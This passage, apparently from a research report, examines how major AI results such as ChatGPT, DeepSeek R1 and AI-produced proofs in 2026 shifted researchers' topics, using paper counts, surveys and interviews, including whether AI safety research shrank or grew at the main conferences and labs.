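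Some gains held up. DeepScaleR, built from the same small R1 model, reached 37.0% on the 2024 problems and 30.3% on the 2025 problems, where the starting model scored 22.3%. Open Reasoner Zero, which applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model with no R1 training, also did consistently well. Models trained to imitate worked solutions improved more reliably than most of those trained with reinforcement learning. The rush produced useful results, but far fewer than one would expect from the number of papers.

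A group that tested a new reward only on Qwen could see a large improvement even if the reward was worthless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen maths model with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

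Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares three explanations:

- The training algorithm limits how much each update can change the model, and this limit happens to strengthen habits the model already has. Shao and colleagues favour this explanation. In their experiments, the share of answers in which Qwen reasoned by writing computer code rose from 65% to over 90%.
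- Qwen may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.
- Strong models may improve under random rewards whatever their family, since some models other than Qwen have done so too.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a simpler objection after examining seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported scores for the original model that were well below its official or standardised results. Poor instructions or answer formats can cause such low scores, and training may then do little more than teach the model the right format. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the original did when tested properly. This criticism isn't fully independent of the retests, because Prabhu worked on both and the comparison uses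 some of the same scores.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, crowding wastes effort when newcomers mostly repeat what others are doing. Many groups here trained the same family of models on similar problems and used the same tests, so a flaw in the shared model or test could affect all their results, and ten such papers may provide little more evidence than one.

The weak results fit Hill and Stein's findings on hurried work, but the corrections came much sooner than in structural biology. Hochlehnert and colleagues published their retests within three months of R1's release. Retesting a released model takes far less work than growing new crystals, so public models may partly make up for AI's lack of public quality scores.

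### Cause or coincidence

A rise in papers after a flagship result doesn't show that the result caused it. Khanbayov and Kurban say the causes of the growth they found are outside the scope of their study. The timing of that growth is also hard to establish, because their 2023 count includes ICLR and CVPR papers submitted before ChatGPT came out. Some of that year's increase therefore can't be a response to ChatGPT.

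Contaldi's monthly data are more precise but still leave the date uncertain. When he looked for a single change in arXiv's growth since the pandemic, the best date was the turn of 2022–2023, just after ChatGPT's release. When he allowed for two changes, the first moved to the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT, and the second fell around the start of 2026. The first change also coincided with a recovery from a post-pandemic dip, and he could not separate the two.

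A clear date would not show that ChatGPT caused the increase in papers either. Better hardware and methods could have led both OpenAI to build ChatGPT and academics to study language models. In that case, the number of papers would have grown even without ChatGPT, although probably more slowly. Topic counts also lack a comparison group like the one Hill and Stein had for AlphaFold2.

The R1 case is stronger because the later projects used R1's models, answers and training method. R1 therefore shaped the work, and many of those exact projects could not have existed without it. But the researchers might have studied reasoning anyway, since o1 had already made it a prominent topic.

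### Fewer people or a smaller share

Khanbayov and Kurban write that language models have displaced older language tasks, but their counts mostly show a loss of share. The number of papers at the five conferences with no language-model keyword nearly doubled, from more than 8,390 in 2022 to about 16,080 in 2025, while their share of all papers fell from at least 96% to 81%. There may still be less of this other work than there would have been without the growth of language-model research.

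Individual topics can still shrink. At CVPR, papers on neural radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 in 2023. A newer method for the same purpose, 3D Gaussian splatting, reached about 38 papers in 2025. Many of the same researchers may have switched methods, in which case the problem lost no attention.

Counts of older topics don't always agree. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grouped more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by meaning and found that machine translation and graph-based methods were flat or declining. Khanbayov and Kurban found that graph neural networks were still growing. Missing data may explain part of the difference, since Xue and colleagues had only 18,145 papers for 2025, compared with 25,538 for 2024, even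 though the major conferences were growing.

A topic can also lose papers without losing people. If a translation researcher starts using a large language model and changes the keywords to match, the count may show one fewer translation paper even though the researcher still works on translation. The number of papers can also stay the same while experienced researchers leave a topic and students replace them. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to follow individual authors for several years and record which topics they took up and which they dropped.

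Conference counts also depend on how many papers the organisers accept. ICLR (2026) received 68% more submissions than the year before but accepted only 45% more papers. If reviewers prefer fashionable topics, counts of accepted papers will exaggerate the shift in what people are working on.

AI agents now make paper counts a poorer measure of human effort. Contaldi found that mathematics papers with no computer science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, after companies released agents able to carry out long tasks. The main AI category had no similar jump. He used an agent for his own study and had a complete draft in less than four hours, though he thought the work would normally take at least a week. He concludes that publication counts in the affected fields are no longer comparable with those from before late 2025.

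New limits on submissions will distort the counts further. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month. For its 2027 conference, ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions, or one if they are new to publishing. A flagship result that attracts many newcomers may therefore have a less visible effect on paper counts than ChatGPT did.

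## Testimony: why researchers say they changed topic

Paper counts show that many AI researchers moved to language models, but only the researchers can say what they gave up and why. The best testimony comes from natural language processing, because large language models disrupted that field first and three groups questioned its researchers within a few years.

The earliest record is a survey from May and June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT's release. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers whether they agreed with about 30 disputed statements. They analysed 327 replies from people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had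 heard about the survey on Twitter.

In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. They recruited participants through recommendations and sought variety in seniority and research area. All participants had published at least three papers. The sample lacked researchers from non-Western institutions.

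Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, many of them prominent, for its April 2025 oral history. Some were recalling events from almost eight years earlier. The three records also overlap, because Julian Michael and Sam Bowman both helped run the survey and gave interviews to Quanta. All three records include few people who gave up research early.

The survey does show that the shock was real, because it recorded opinions before ChatGPT was released. Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta that he had dismissed the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence, "and then ChatGPT comes out."

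### Problems that looked solved

Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared "in a day". R. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that researchers often lose a project to a rival, but that ChatGPT ended entire types of research. Some no longer interested anyone, and others were no longer practical for academics. The impractical ones may still need work that academics can't afford to do.

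Doctoral students had the most to lose, and paper counts capture little of how they were affected. Dugan said that many who had already started their dissertations "had to pivot hard" because their topics no longer offered any intellectual work beyond applying a language model. Nobody he knew left, but some put in less effort or became cynical. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas considered dropping out because the important work seemed to be happening in companies, but stayed.

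It is less clear how many of the abandoned problems had been solved. When Gururaja and colleagues asked people what they meant by "solving" a problem, most fell back on the weaker claim that a model could solve a benchmark (a standard test) but could rarely or never solve the problem behind it. Anna Rogers, the former postdoc who had turned to BERT because it was trending, told Quanta that she wasn't worried about her field because she didn't think anyone had solved language.

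### Easy papers and cautious reviewers

Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees described a cycle that follows each major new method. In the first wave, researchers apply the method to one task after another. Most interviewees thought this work obvious and gave it little status, but it was likely to succeed and attracted citations. Asked which of their own papers were of this kind, one joked that you could find them by sorting their Google Scholar page by citations. Others had written such papers early in their careers in case their riskier projects failed. This supports the theory of hot areas.

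In the second wave, the easy results run out and more people study the method's flaws, including its biases, and how it works internally. If safety research follows this pattern, a flagship result could draw people away from it at first and bring them in later. But the second wave takes time, and another flagship result may start a new first wave before the second has got far.

Several interviewees blamed reviewers for keeping people close to the current fashion. One said anyone who tries to break with it will get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". More often, interviewees blamed the field's rapid growth, which had left much of the reviewing to inexperienced researchers. Another interviewee recalled that academics could once publish without matching the accuracy of Google's systems, but said they no longer could.

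Opinion about studying company models changed quickly. Bowman told Quanta that for a while after GPT-3 came out, colleagues frowned on papers mainly about it because it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use. By December 2023, Dugan found a leading language conference full of work on prompting and evaluating language models. He felt there were "more people there than good research ideas".

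Researchers may also keep following a fashion that most of them privately doubt. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, respondents predicted that 47% of their peers would agree with the statement about scaling, almost three times the share who did. Michael and colleagues warn that junior researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they think the community doesn't value it. The survey didn't test whether anyone had avoided a topic for this reason, and the statement about scaling was extreme.

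### Hardware and software

Many of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed felt that academics could no longer build large systems, and one feared "an upper class of AI". Beltagy drew a similar lesson from ChatGPT, but he had more resources than most academics. He and his colleagues began building language models from scratch, which led to OLMo, a fully open model released in 2024. Researchers at large companies also told Gururaja and colleagues that they were short of computing power, so a shortage can't by itself explain why academics changed topic.

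Free software had a less obvious influence on what people studied. Interviewees said shared tools had cut the time new students needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. In the race model, the tools made entry easier, but only for research that suited them. Anyone with a different idea still had to build the tools for it, and one interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, although some only mentioned it without using it.

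### Curiosity and reasons to resist

Some researchers changed topic because the new models interested them. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave GPT-3 logic questions to show his group that it was a "party trick", but had to admit that it was much more. McCoy said that language models had made it possible to test linguistic questions that had long been matters of philosophical debate. He still thought he would get the most joy from studying grammar and human cognition, but was happy to work on AI because it was one of the most useful things he could do.

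Flagship results discouraged other researchers. After GPT-3, Rogers was considering another benchmark but stopped seeing the point, because finding out what the model could do seemed like "product testing for free". Emily Bender of the University of Washington regards the shift to chatbots as a dead end. Yejin Choi of Stanford made the limits of language models her main subject in 2024, then began thinking about other problems because she didn't want to be only a naysayer.

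Quanta's interviewees spoke under their own names, which may have led them to cite curiosity and principle, more flattering motives than the need for another paper. Gururaja and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous, which may be why those people talked more openly about easy papers and citations. Neither study measured how much each reason mattered, so the number of people who mention a reason is a poor guide to its influence.

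### Theorists after the proofs of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, theoretical computer scientists began describing a similar upheaval as it happened, so hindsight has had less time to affect their accounts. One of the most dramatic results refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. On 26 October, OpenAI released an algorithm for which the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, roughly as *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*).

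Two days later, Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs. Both had aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm. The week before, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he hoped people would produce simpler versions of important AI proofs, perhaps with AI's help.

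The refutation also gave new work to Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. They joined Ryan Williams of MIT to check and explain the result. According to 许 (2026), in the China Science Daily report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable. The three worked without pay and helped produce a clearer version before the release. They now plan a working group to write a fully readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of the year and an in-person meeting in 2027.

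These reports show how quickly theorists responded but contain little about what they set aside. Spending two days on a proof is also very different from changing careers. Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives a fuller account on his blog of the response to an earlier proof. His wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, and she spent almost all of the next few weeks trying to understand it.

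Aaronson says that researchers elsewhere also rushed to understand and explain the new proofs, "because what else do we do?" He warns that this work may be competitive and bring little credit. If so, the race model can't easily explain why they do it, since someone else already has the credit for being first. Loyalty to their craft is a better explanation, although a researcher who explains a famous proof well may still gain a reputation for it.

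Other theorists lost projects they had only planned. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a limit on how well players can do when they play many copies of a quantum game at once, but left a stronger version open. An OpenAI model solved it in summer 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he "always intended to come back to it". His publication record would not show the loss of a project he had only planned. He was pleased that the proof started from where his paper had stopped.

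In a guest post on Aaronson's blog in September, Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra admitted that their own research had mostly consisted of solving well-specified problems, which AI can increasingly do. They want theorists to spend more time on new definitions, questions and explanations, but think reviewers often mark such papers down when the proofs are not difficult. They therefore propose a separate conference track in which reviewers would ignore the difficulty of the proofs and authors could submit computer-checked certificates instead of written proofs.

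Attention has also shifted to problems that AI has not solved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow writes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has brought new interest to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He welcomes new readers to his blog but advises them not to expect AI to settle the question soon. An increase in readers does not necessarily mean that more researchers are working on the problem.

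Most of these accounts come from established academics, who can safely wait and see. Reingold (2026), in *A Subversive Message of Hope*, urges theorists to shape their own future, but acknowledges that he writes from a comfortable and secure position. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, tells senior researchers to stop dwelling on the end of their profession and to help their students.

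In *When We Did Research By Hand*, Emmy Liu (2026) looks back on the doctorate in language processing she began at Carnegie Mellon in 2021. Younger students ask her what to work on and whether a five-year doctorate still makes sense. She doesn't know, and her own mentors are uncertain too. In *PL research is dead, the age of PL exploration is just beginning!*, Kiran Gopinathan (2026) is more cheerful. Most people in a recent email discussion among programming-language researchers were gloomy about their field, but he has "never been more excited", because new problems appear daily and he can answer questions much faster.

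### Safety's reputation and the question of access

None of Quanta's interviewees describes leaving safety research because of a flagship result. This is weak evidence against crowding out, because Quanta chose them for their work on language, and few had worked on safety. Safety also had trouble attracting academics for reasons unrelated to competition from other topics.

Until recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer. Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Krueger has written that confident but unsupported claims on LessWrong, the online forum where many alignment researchers publish, put off established academics.

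Still, many language researchers took the risks of AI seriously before ChatGPT, even if they weren't working on them. In the 2022 survey, 58% agreed that understanding the possible development of artificial general intelligence, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field. And 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A flagship result may have made safety research respectable for people who already thought it mattered.

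A reputation for difficulty can also discourage people. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it is considered hard. He was talking about mathematics, where AI has since found easy proofs of some conjectures thought to be hard. The same could happen in alignment, although solutions there are harder to check.

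Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students for it. Transformer links the change to wider acceptance that AI could transform society. Flagship results probably contributed to that acceptance, but the article doesn't separate their effect from that of funding or public debate. Transformer's main funder also pays for much safety research, though the article is largely critical of the safety community.

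Some recruits to safety research come from fields that AI has upended. In September, Aaronson urged mathematical researchers who wanted to confront the changes directly to join the "dozens" of colleagues who had moved to alignment. He cited Mike Winer, a theoretical physicist who left academia for the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley after becoming convinced that very capable AI was coming. Winer clearly entered safety research because of AI progress, but Aaronson doesn't say whether a particular result prompted the move.

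Academics who want to work on safety may still doubt that they can do it at a university. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they must join a company to work on the most advanced models, and that without access their work can feel less relevant. But access varies within the companies too, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Some academics may therefore leave universities because they overestimate what they would gain by moving, just as structural biologists overestimate what they would lose by coming second.

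Joining a company can also restrict what a researcher works on. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. If researchers expected the company to block a paper, they had less reason to start the project. This is one person's account, but publication records and interviews with academics would miss projects that were never started.

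In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities and companies most often gave him for not publishing at conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write. Counts of conference papers therefore miss some of the work of those most worried about AI, and a rise in safety papers may partly reflect existing safety researchers starting to submit.

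## Paper counts: whether safety research shrank or grew

Safety research has grown at the main machine learning conferences since ChatGPT came out. Two teams counted papers in 2026, and both found that the number of safety papers grew at least sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, while safety's share of all papers roughly quadrupled. It is less clear why safety research grew, how much of the growth was new effort, and whether these conferences are representative of the rest of AI research.

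### Two counts of conference papers

The AI Safety Research Tracker is a public dataset of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* presented it in July 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covered work on misalignment and on the most advanced models. The other classes were ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and a mixed class for truthfulness, reliability and explanations of a model's output.

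*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. It covered the same three conferences plus AAAI (a general AI conference), three conferences on language processing and three on ethics and society. A first pass with a DeepSeek model picked out 3,172 possible safety papers, including doubtful ones. A second pass, with longer instructions, scored how central safety was to each paper and dropped those that mentioned it only in passing, which left 2,182.

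| | Tracker: all papers | Tracker: safety | Share | Silva and Oduro: all papers | Silva and Oduro: safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | | | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 8,302 | 126 in 2021–22 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 8,633 | (see 2021) | |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
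| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (partial) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | | | |

The Tracker's 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, so two conferences have already accepted more safety papers this year than all three did in 2025.

The close match between the two counts is limited evidence that they are accurate. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers, so the counts mostly cover the same research. Both teams also used DeepSeek models and nearly the same definitions. Silva and Oduro's 19 safety topics include all 17 of the Tracker's. If DeepSeek models misclassify safety research, both counts will be wrong in the same way.

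Silva and Oduro checked for this by repeating both passes on samples of papers with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models' labels matched on 98% of papers in the first pass and 85% in the second. Most papers pass the second test, however, so many of those matches could occur by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the second pass scored only 0.46. One author then read the papers on which the labels differed and sided with the original label in 29 of 34 cases.

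The second pass affects how large the growth appears. Without it, safety's share would be about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. The share would then have risen three- to fourfold, from roughly 2% in 2020 to 8% in 2025, rather than 13-fold as in the final figures. The gain is about six percentage points either way, a figure much more dependable than multiples that start from a few dozen papers, or from the nine papers of 2019.

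### What the increase means for crowding out

The arithmetic for 2023 to 2025 is similar in both counts:

| | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Additional papers of all kinds | 5,630 | 9,424 |
| Additional safety papers | 643 | 1,122 |
| Safety's share of the additional papers | 11% | 12% |
| Additional papers on everything else | 4,987 | 8,302 |
| Growth in safety papers | 7.4-fold | 8.0-fold |
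| Growth in all other papers | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold |

By the Tracker's count, about one paper in 66 was on safety in 2023, compared with about one in nine of the papers added over the next two years.

Safety papers at these conferences therefore increased in both number and share, while papers on other topics also increased, by 4,987. If safety had kept its 2023 share, it would have had about 187 papers in 2025 instead of 744. Even if each of the 557 extra papers displaced a paper on another topic, the other topics together lost less than 5% of the papers they would have had.

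Both the number of safety papers and their share rose. In the earlier example based on Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, both rose only when safety work itself became more rewarding. Safety papers probably became more rewarding, or easier to write and publish, after 2022.

The claim that there would have been more safety research without flagship results is harder to test. ChatGPT reduced safety research on balance at the Tracker's three conferences only if the number of safety papers would otherwise have grown more than 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, or about 2.5-fold every year. At the average growth rate of 2020 to 2022, there would have been about 120 safety papers in 2025, and doubling every year would have produced only 384. The 2020 to 2022 rate is based on very few papers, and safety research might have sped up for other reasons, but a net loss at these conferences looks unlikely.

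Safety research could still have suffered a short-lived loss if researchers left before newcomers could replace them. A project dropped in December 2022 would probably have produced a paper in 2023 or early 2024. Safety papers doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024, so other projects more than made up for any that disappeared, although the net figures can't show how many did.

### Why the number rose

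There are several possible explanations for the rise, and they differ in how much new safety research they imply.

ChatGPT and its successors gave safety researchers something to study. The timing is consistent with this, since safety research grew fastest in 2024, the first year in which all three of the Tracker's conferences considered only papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of papers on language models rose about fivefold at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, while safety's share rose about sixfold at the Tracker's three conferences. The two shares probably would not have risen so closely together if language models had been drawing researchers away from safety.

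Public concern may also have brought people into safety research. After ChatGPT, more students may have wanted to work on safety, more reviewers may have thought it important, and more employers may have hired for it. The effect of concern is hard to separate from the effect of having new models to study, because both arrived in the same months and ChatGPT helped cause both. Either would count as crowding in, since a flagship result brought new effort to safety. The distinction matters more for predicting future safety work, because concern can fade while the models remain available. Interviews with newcomers could help separate the two effects, as could comparing safety topics that need a capable chatbot with topics that don't. Concern should increase work on both kinds of topic, while new models should mainly increase work on the first.

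A third possibility is that researchers carried on with the same work and it began to count as safety. This can happen even if no one rewords their papers to follow fashion, because the definitions depend on the type of model. Silva and Oduro classify an attack that fools an image classifier as reliability, but an attack on a language model as safety. They classify training a model to protect people's data as ethics, but extracting private data from a language model as safety. A security researcher who spent 2021 tricking image classifiers and 2024 tricking chatbots would therefore count as having moved into safety without changing specialism.

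A reliability researcher who now studies the safety of more capable systems has done more than relabel their work, but adds less to the field than a newcomer with new skills. A simple test would measure how the combined share of reliability and safety papers changed. If it stayed flat while safety's share rose, most of the growth came from researchers moving from reliability to safety. A better test would compare the methods in individual authors' papers before and after 2022, with words like "safety" and "alignment" hidden from the judges.

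Established safety researchers who have started submitting to conferences probably account for only a small part of the rise, since the Tracker's makers could verify a link to a safety organisation or funder on their list for just 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, too few to change this conclusion much.

Finally, the classifiers may wrongly label some papers as safety research, but a constant error rate can't explain the rise. In 2019 the Tracker's model put only 0.3% of papers in the safety class, so at most 0.3% of papers were there by mistake. At that rate, mistakes would account for about 41 of the 744 safety papers in 2025. Mistakes could explain the growth only if they became much more common among later papers, perhaps because authors now mention safety in abstracts about something else. Silva and Oduro's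 second pass was meant to remove such papers, and a larger fraction of candidates passed it in later years. To settle the question, people could label a random sample of papers from each year, including ones the model rejected, without knowing the dates.

The definition of safety research affects the count more than these errors do. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for words associated with safety or ethics, then had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers that used safety terms but no ethics terms, or 2.8% of the total. This is close to the 3.1% that Silva and Oduro found over the same six years, but the papers are mostly different. Silva and Oduro could match 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers to their own set, and had classified only 27% of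 those as safety. They had put most of the others in reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller counted work such as making models robust to unusual data as safety.

### Why another count stayed near 2%

People still cite an older estimate that safety makes up only about 2% of AI research. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated in 2024 that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number had grown by 315%, but safety's share was small because AI research as a whole was growing too. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of those by Chinese authors.

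ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. Their share of AI research was still about 2%, little changed from ETO's earlier count, which didn't include 2023.

By comparison, the Tracker found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. ETO's count is much larger partly because it covers journals and conferences of every kind, and partly because it defines safety much more broadly. ETO includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. This covers fairness, explanations of a model's decisions, and the performance of a self-driving car in unfamiliar conditions, but leaves out most work on privacy. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO then used a classifier to imitate those judgements, largely from keywords. ETO describes the results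 as estimates.

ETO's broader definition should produce a higher share than the Tracker's, and in the early years it did. ETO's 2% for 2017 to 2022 is at least twice the Tracker's figure for any year up to 2022. By 2024 the Tracker's share was higher, at 4.2%. ETO's share stays low because its total includes a lot of applied research in which few people study safety. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024 applied AI to medicine, roughly a tenth of all AI research.

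ETO's newer figures suggest that safety's share of AI research may have risen slightly. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. If the 200,000 medical articles are a tenth of AI research, there are about two million AI articles, and just under 3% of them are about safety. The inputs are rounded, so the apparent rise from 2% may not be real.

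Safety research kept pace with language models at the top conferences, but it appears to have grown more slowly in the broader literature. ETO finds that yearly articles on language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, while safety articles grew by 66% among American authors and 365% among Chinese ones. Part of the difference may come from the classifier, which could miss newer safety work that uses unfamiliar terms. Slower growth also doesn't show that language models displaced safety research, since most of ETO's safety articles are about ordinary reliability and fairness, and their authors may never have considered working on language models.

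### Safety's share of the labs' own research

The labs that produce flagship results also do safety research, and some outsiders have tried to measure how much. Lennart Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a Gemini model to judge from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety research over time. OpenAI's share had been rising and DeepMind's had risen slightly. Anthropic's had clearly fallen, which surprised Finke because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety.

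The apparent fall at Anthropic is poor evidence that the company does less safety research. A reader of the LessWrong version pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate website that Finke hadn't included, and listed 15 examples. If most of the missing posts are recent, their absence alone could produce the decline. Finke also suggested that the company might just have become more vocal about its other work. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science research, which lowers safety's share without showing anything about its work on language models.

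*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. These shares are higher than those at the conferences because the category is broad, covering privacy, bias and reliability in use, and because the total includes only papers on generative AI.

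The 16% is safety's share of the companies' published papers, which can differ widely from its share of their effort. Another reader of Finke's post objected that labs rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, though many still publish safety research. Suppose a lab has 1,000 projects, 50 of them on safety, and publishes 80% of the safety projects but only 20% of the rest. It will publish 40 safety papers out of 230, or 17%, although only 5% of its projects are on safety. If it then publishes just 10% of its other work, safety's share of its papers rises to 30% without any change in the research.

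Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention a report that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons.

Secrecy can't explain the rise at the conferences, though. For the 744 safety papers of 2025 to make up the same share of research as safety papers did in 2023, the companies would have had to withhold about 36,500 other papers, three times as many as the three conferences accepted that year.

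Staff numbers avoid the problem of unpublished work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates from public information that safety teams at the largest AI companies range from under 1% to under 5% of all staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate for Bloomberg and wrote that everyone in the world focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. These figures have the opposite bias to paper counts. Total staff includes salespeople and lawyers, so safety's share of the researchers is probably higher, and engineers outside the safety team may also work on safety.

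Paper counts can also miss the effects of researchers leaving universities for these companies. If a computer vision professor joins a lab and works on safety without publishing, the conferences lose that professor's vision papers and the safety work goes uncounted. If a safety researcher leaves to train more capable models, their safety papers stop, though papers by newcomers may hide the loss in the total. The conference counts omit workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where the Tracker's makers say much of safety research appears. They present their data as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, which is a narrower question than how much safety research exists.

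### Whether safety displaced AI ethics

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that safety is the popular field and has crowded out research on AI ethics. AI ethics deals with harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. Roytburg and Miller call this complaint the "distraction argument", which holds that concern about unlikely but enormous disasters draws talent, money and attention away from people AI is harming now.

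Silva and Oduro apply the argument to racism against Black people. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who held that the modern West treats one kind of person, white and middle-class, as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, AI safety repeats this mistake. Companies' safety policies set thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but hardly any set them for racial discrimination. In this way, they argue, the field decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose is just "bias". They also argue that safety became dominant through political and financial influence.

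In their counts, safety papers first outnumbered ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. Ethics papers also grew, from 318 in 2020, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%.

The three ethics conferences' share of ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025, so ethics researchers did not retreat to their own conferences. At the machine learning and language conferences, ethics made up 4.2% of papers in 2025, about its average over the previous five years. The number of papers focused on race grew from 17 to 69, at about the same rate as ethics papers overall.

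The conference data can't rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety had not become so popular, just as they can't rule out that the popularity of language models slowed the growth of safety. The distraction argument would be stronger if the same people had been choosing between ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within one field, which suggests two separate groups. However, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their data had used terms from both fields, so many researchers could work in either. Following their choices over time would be the best way to test the argument.

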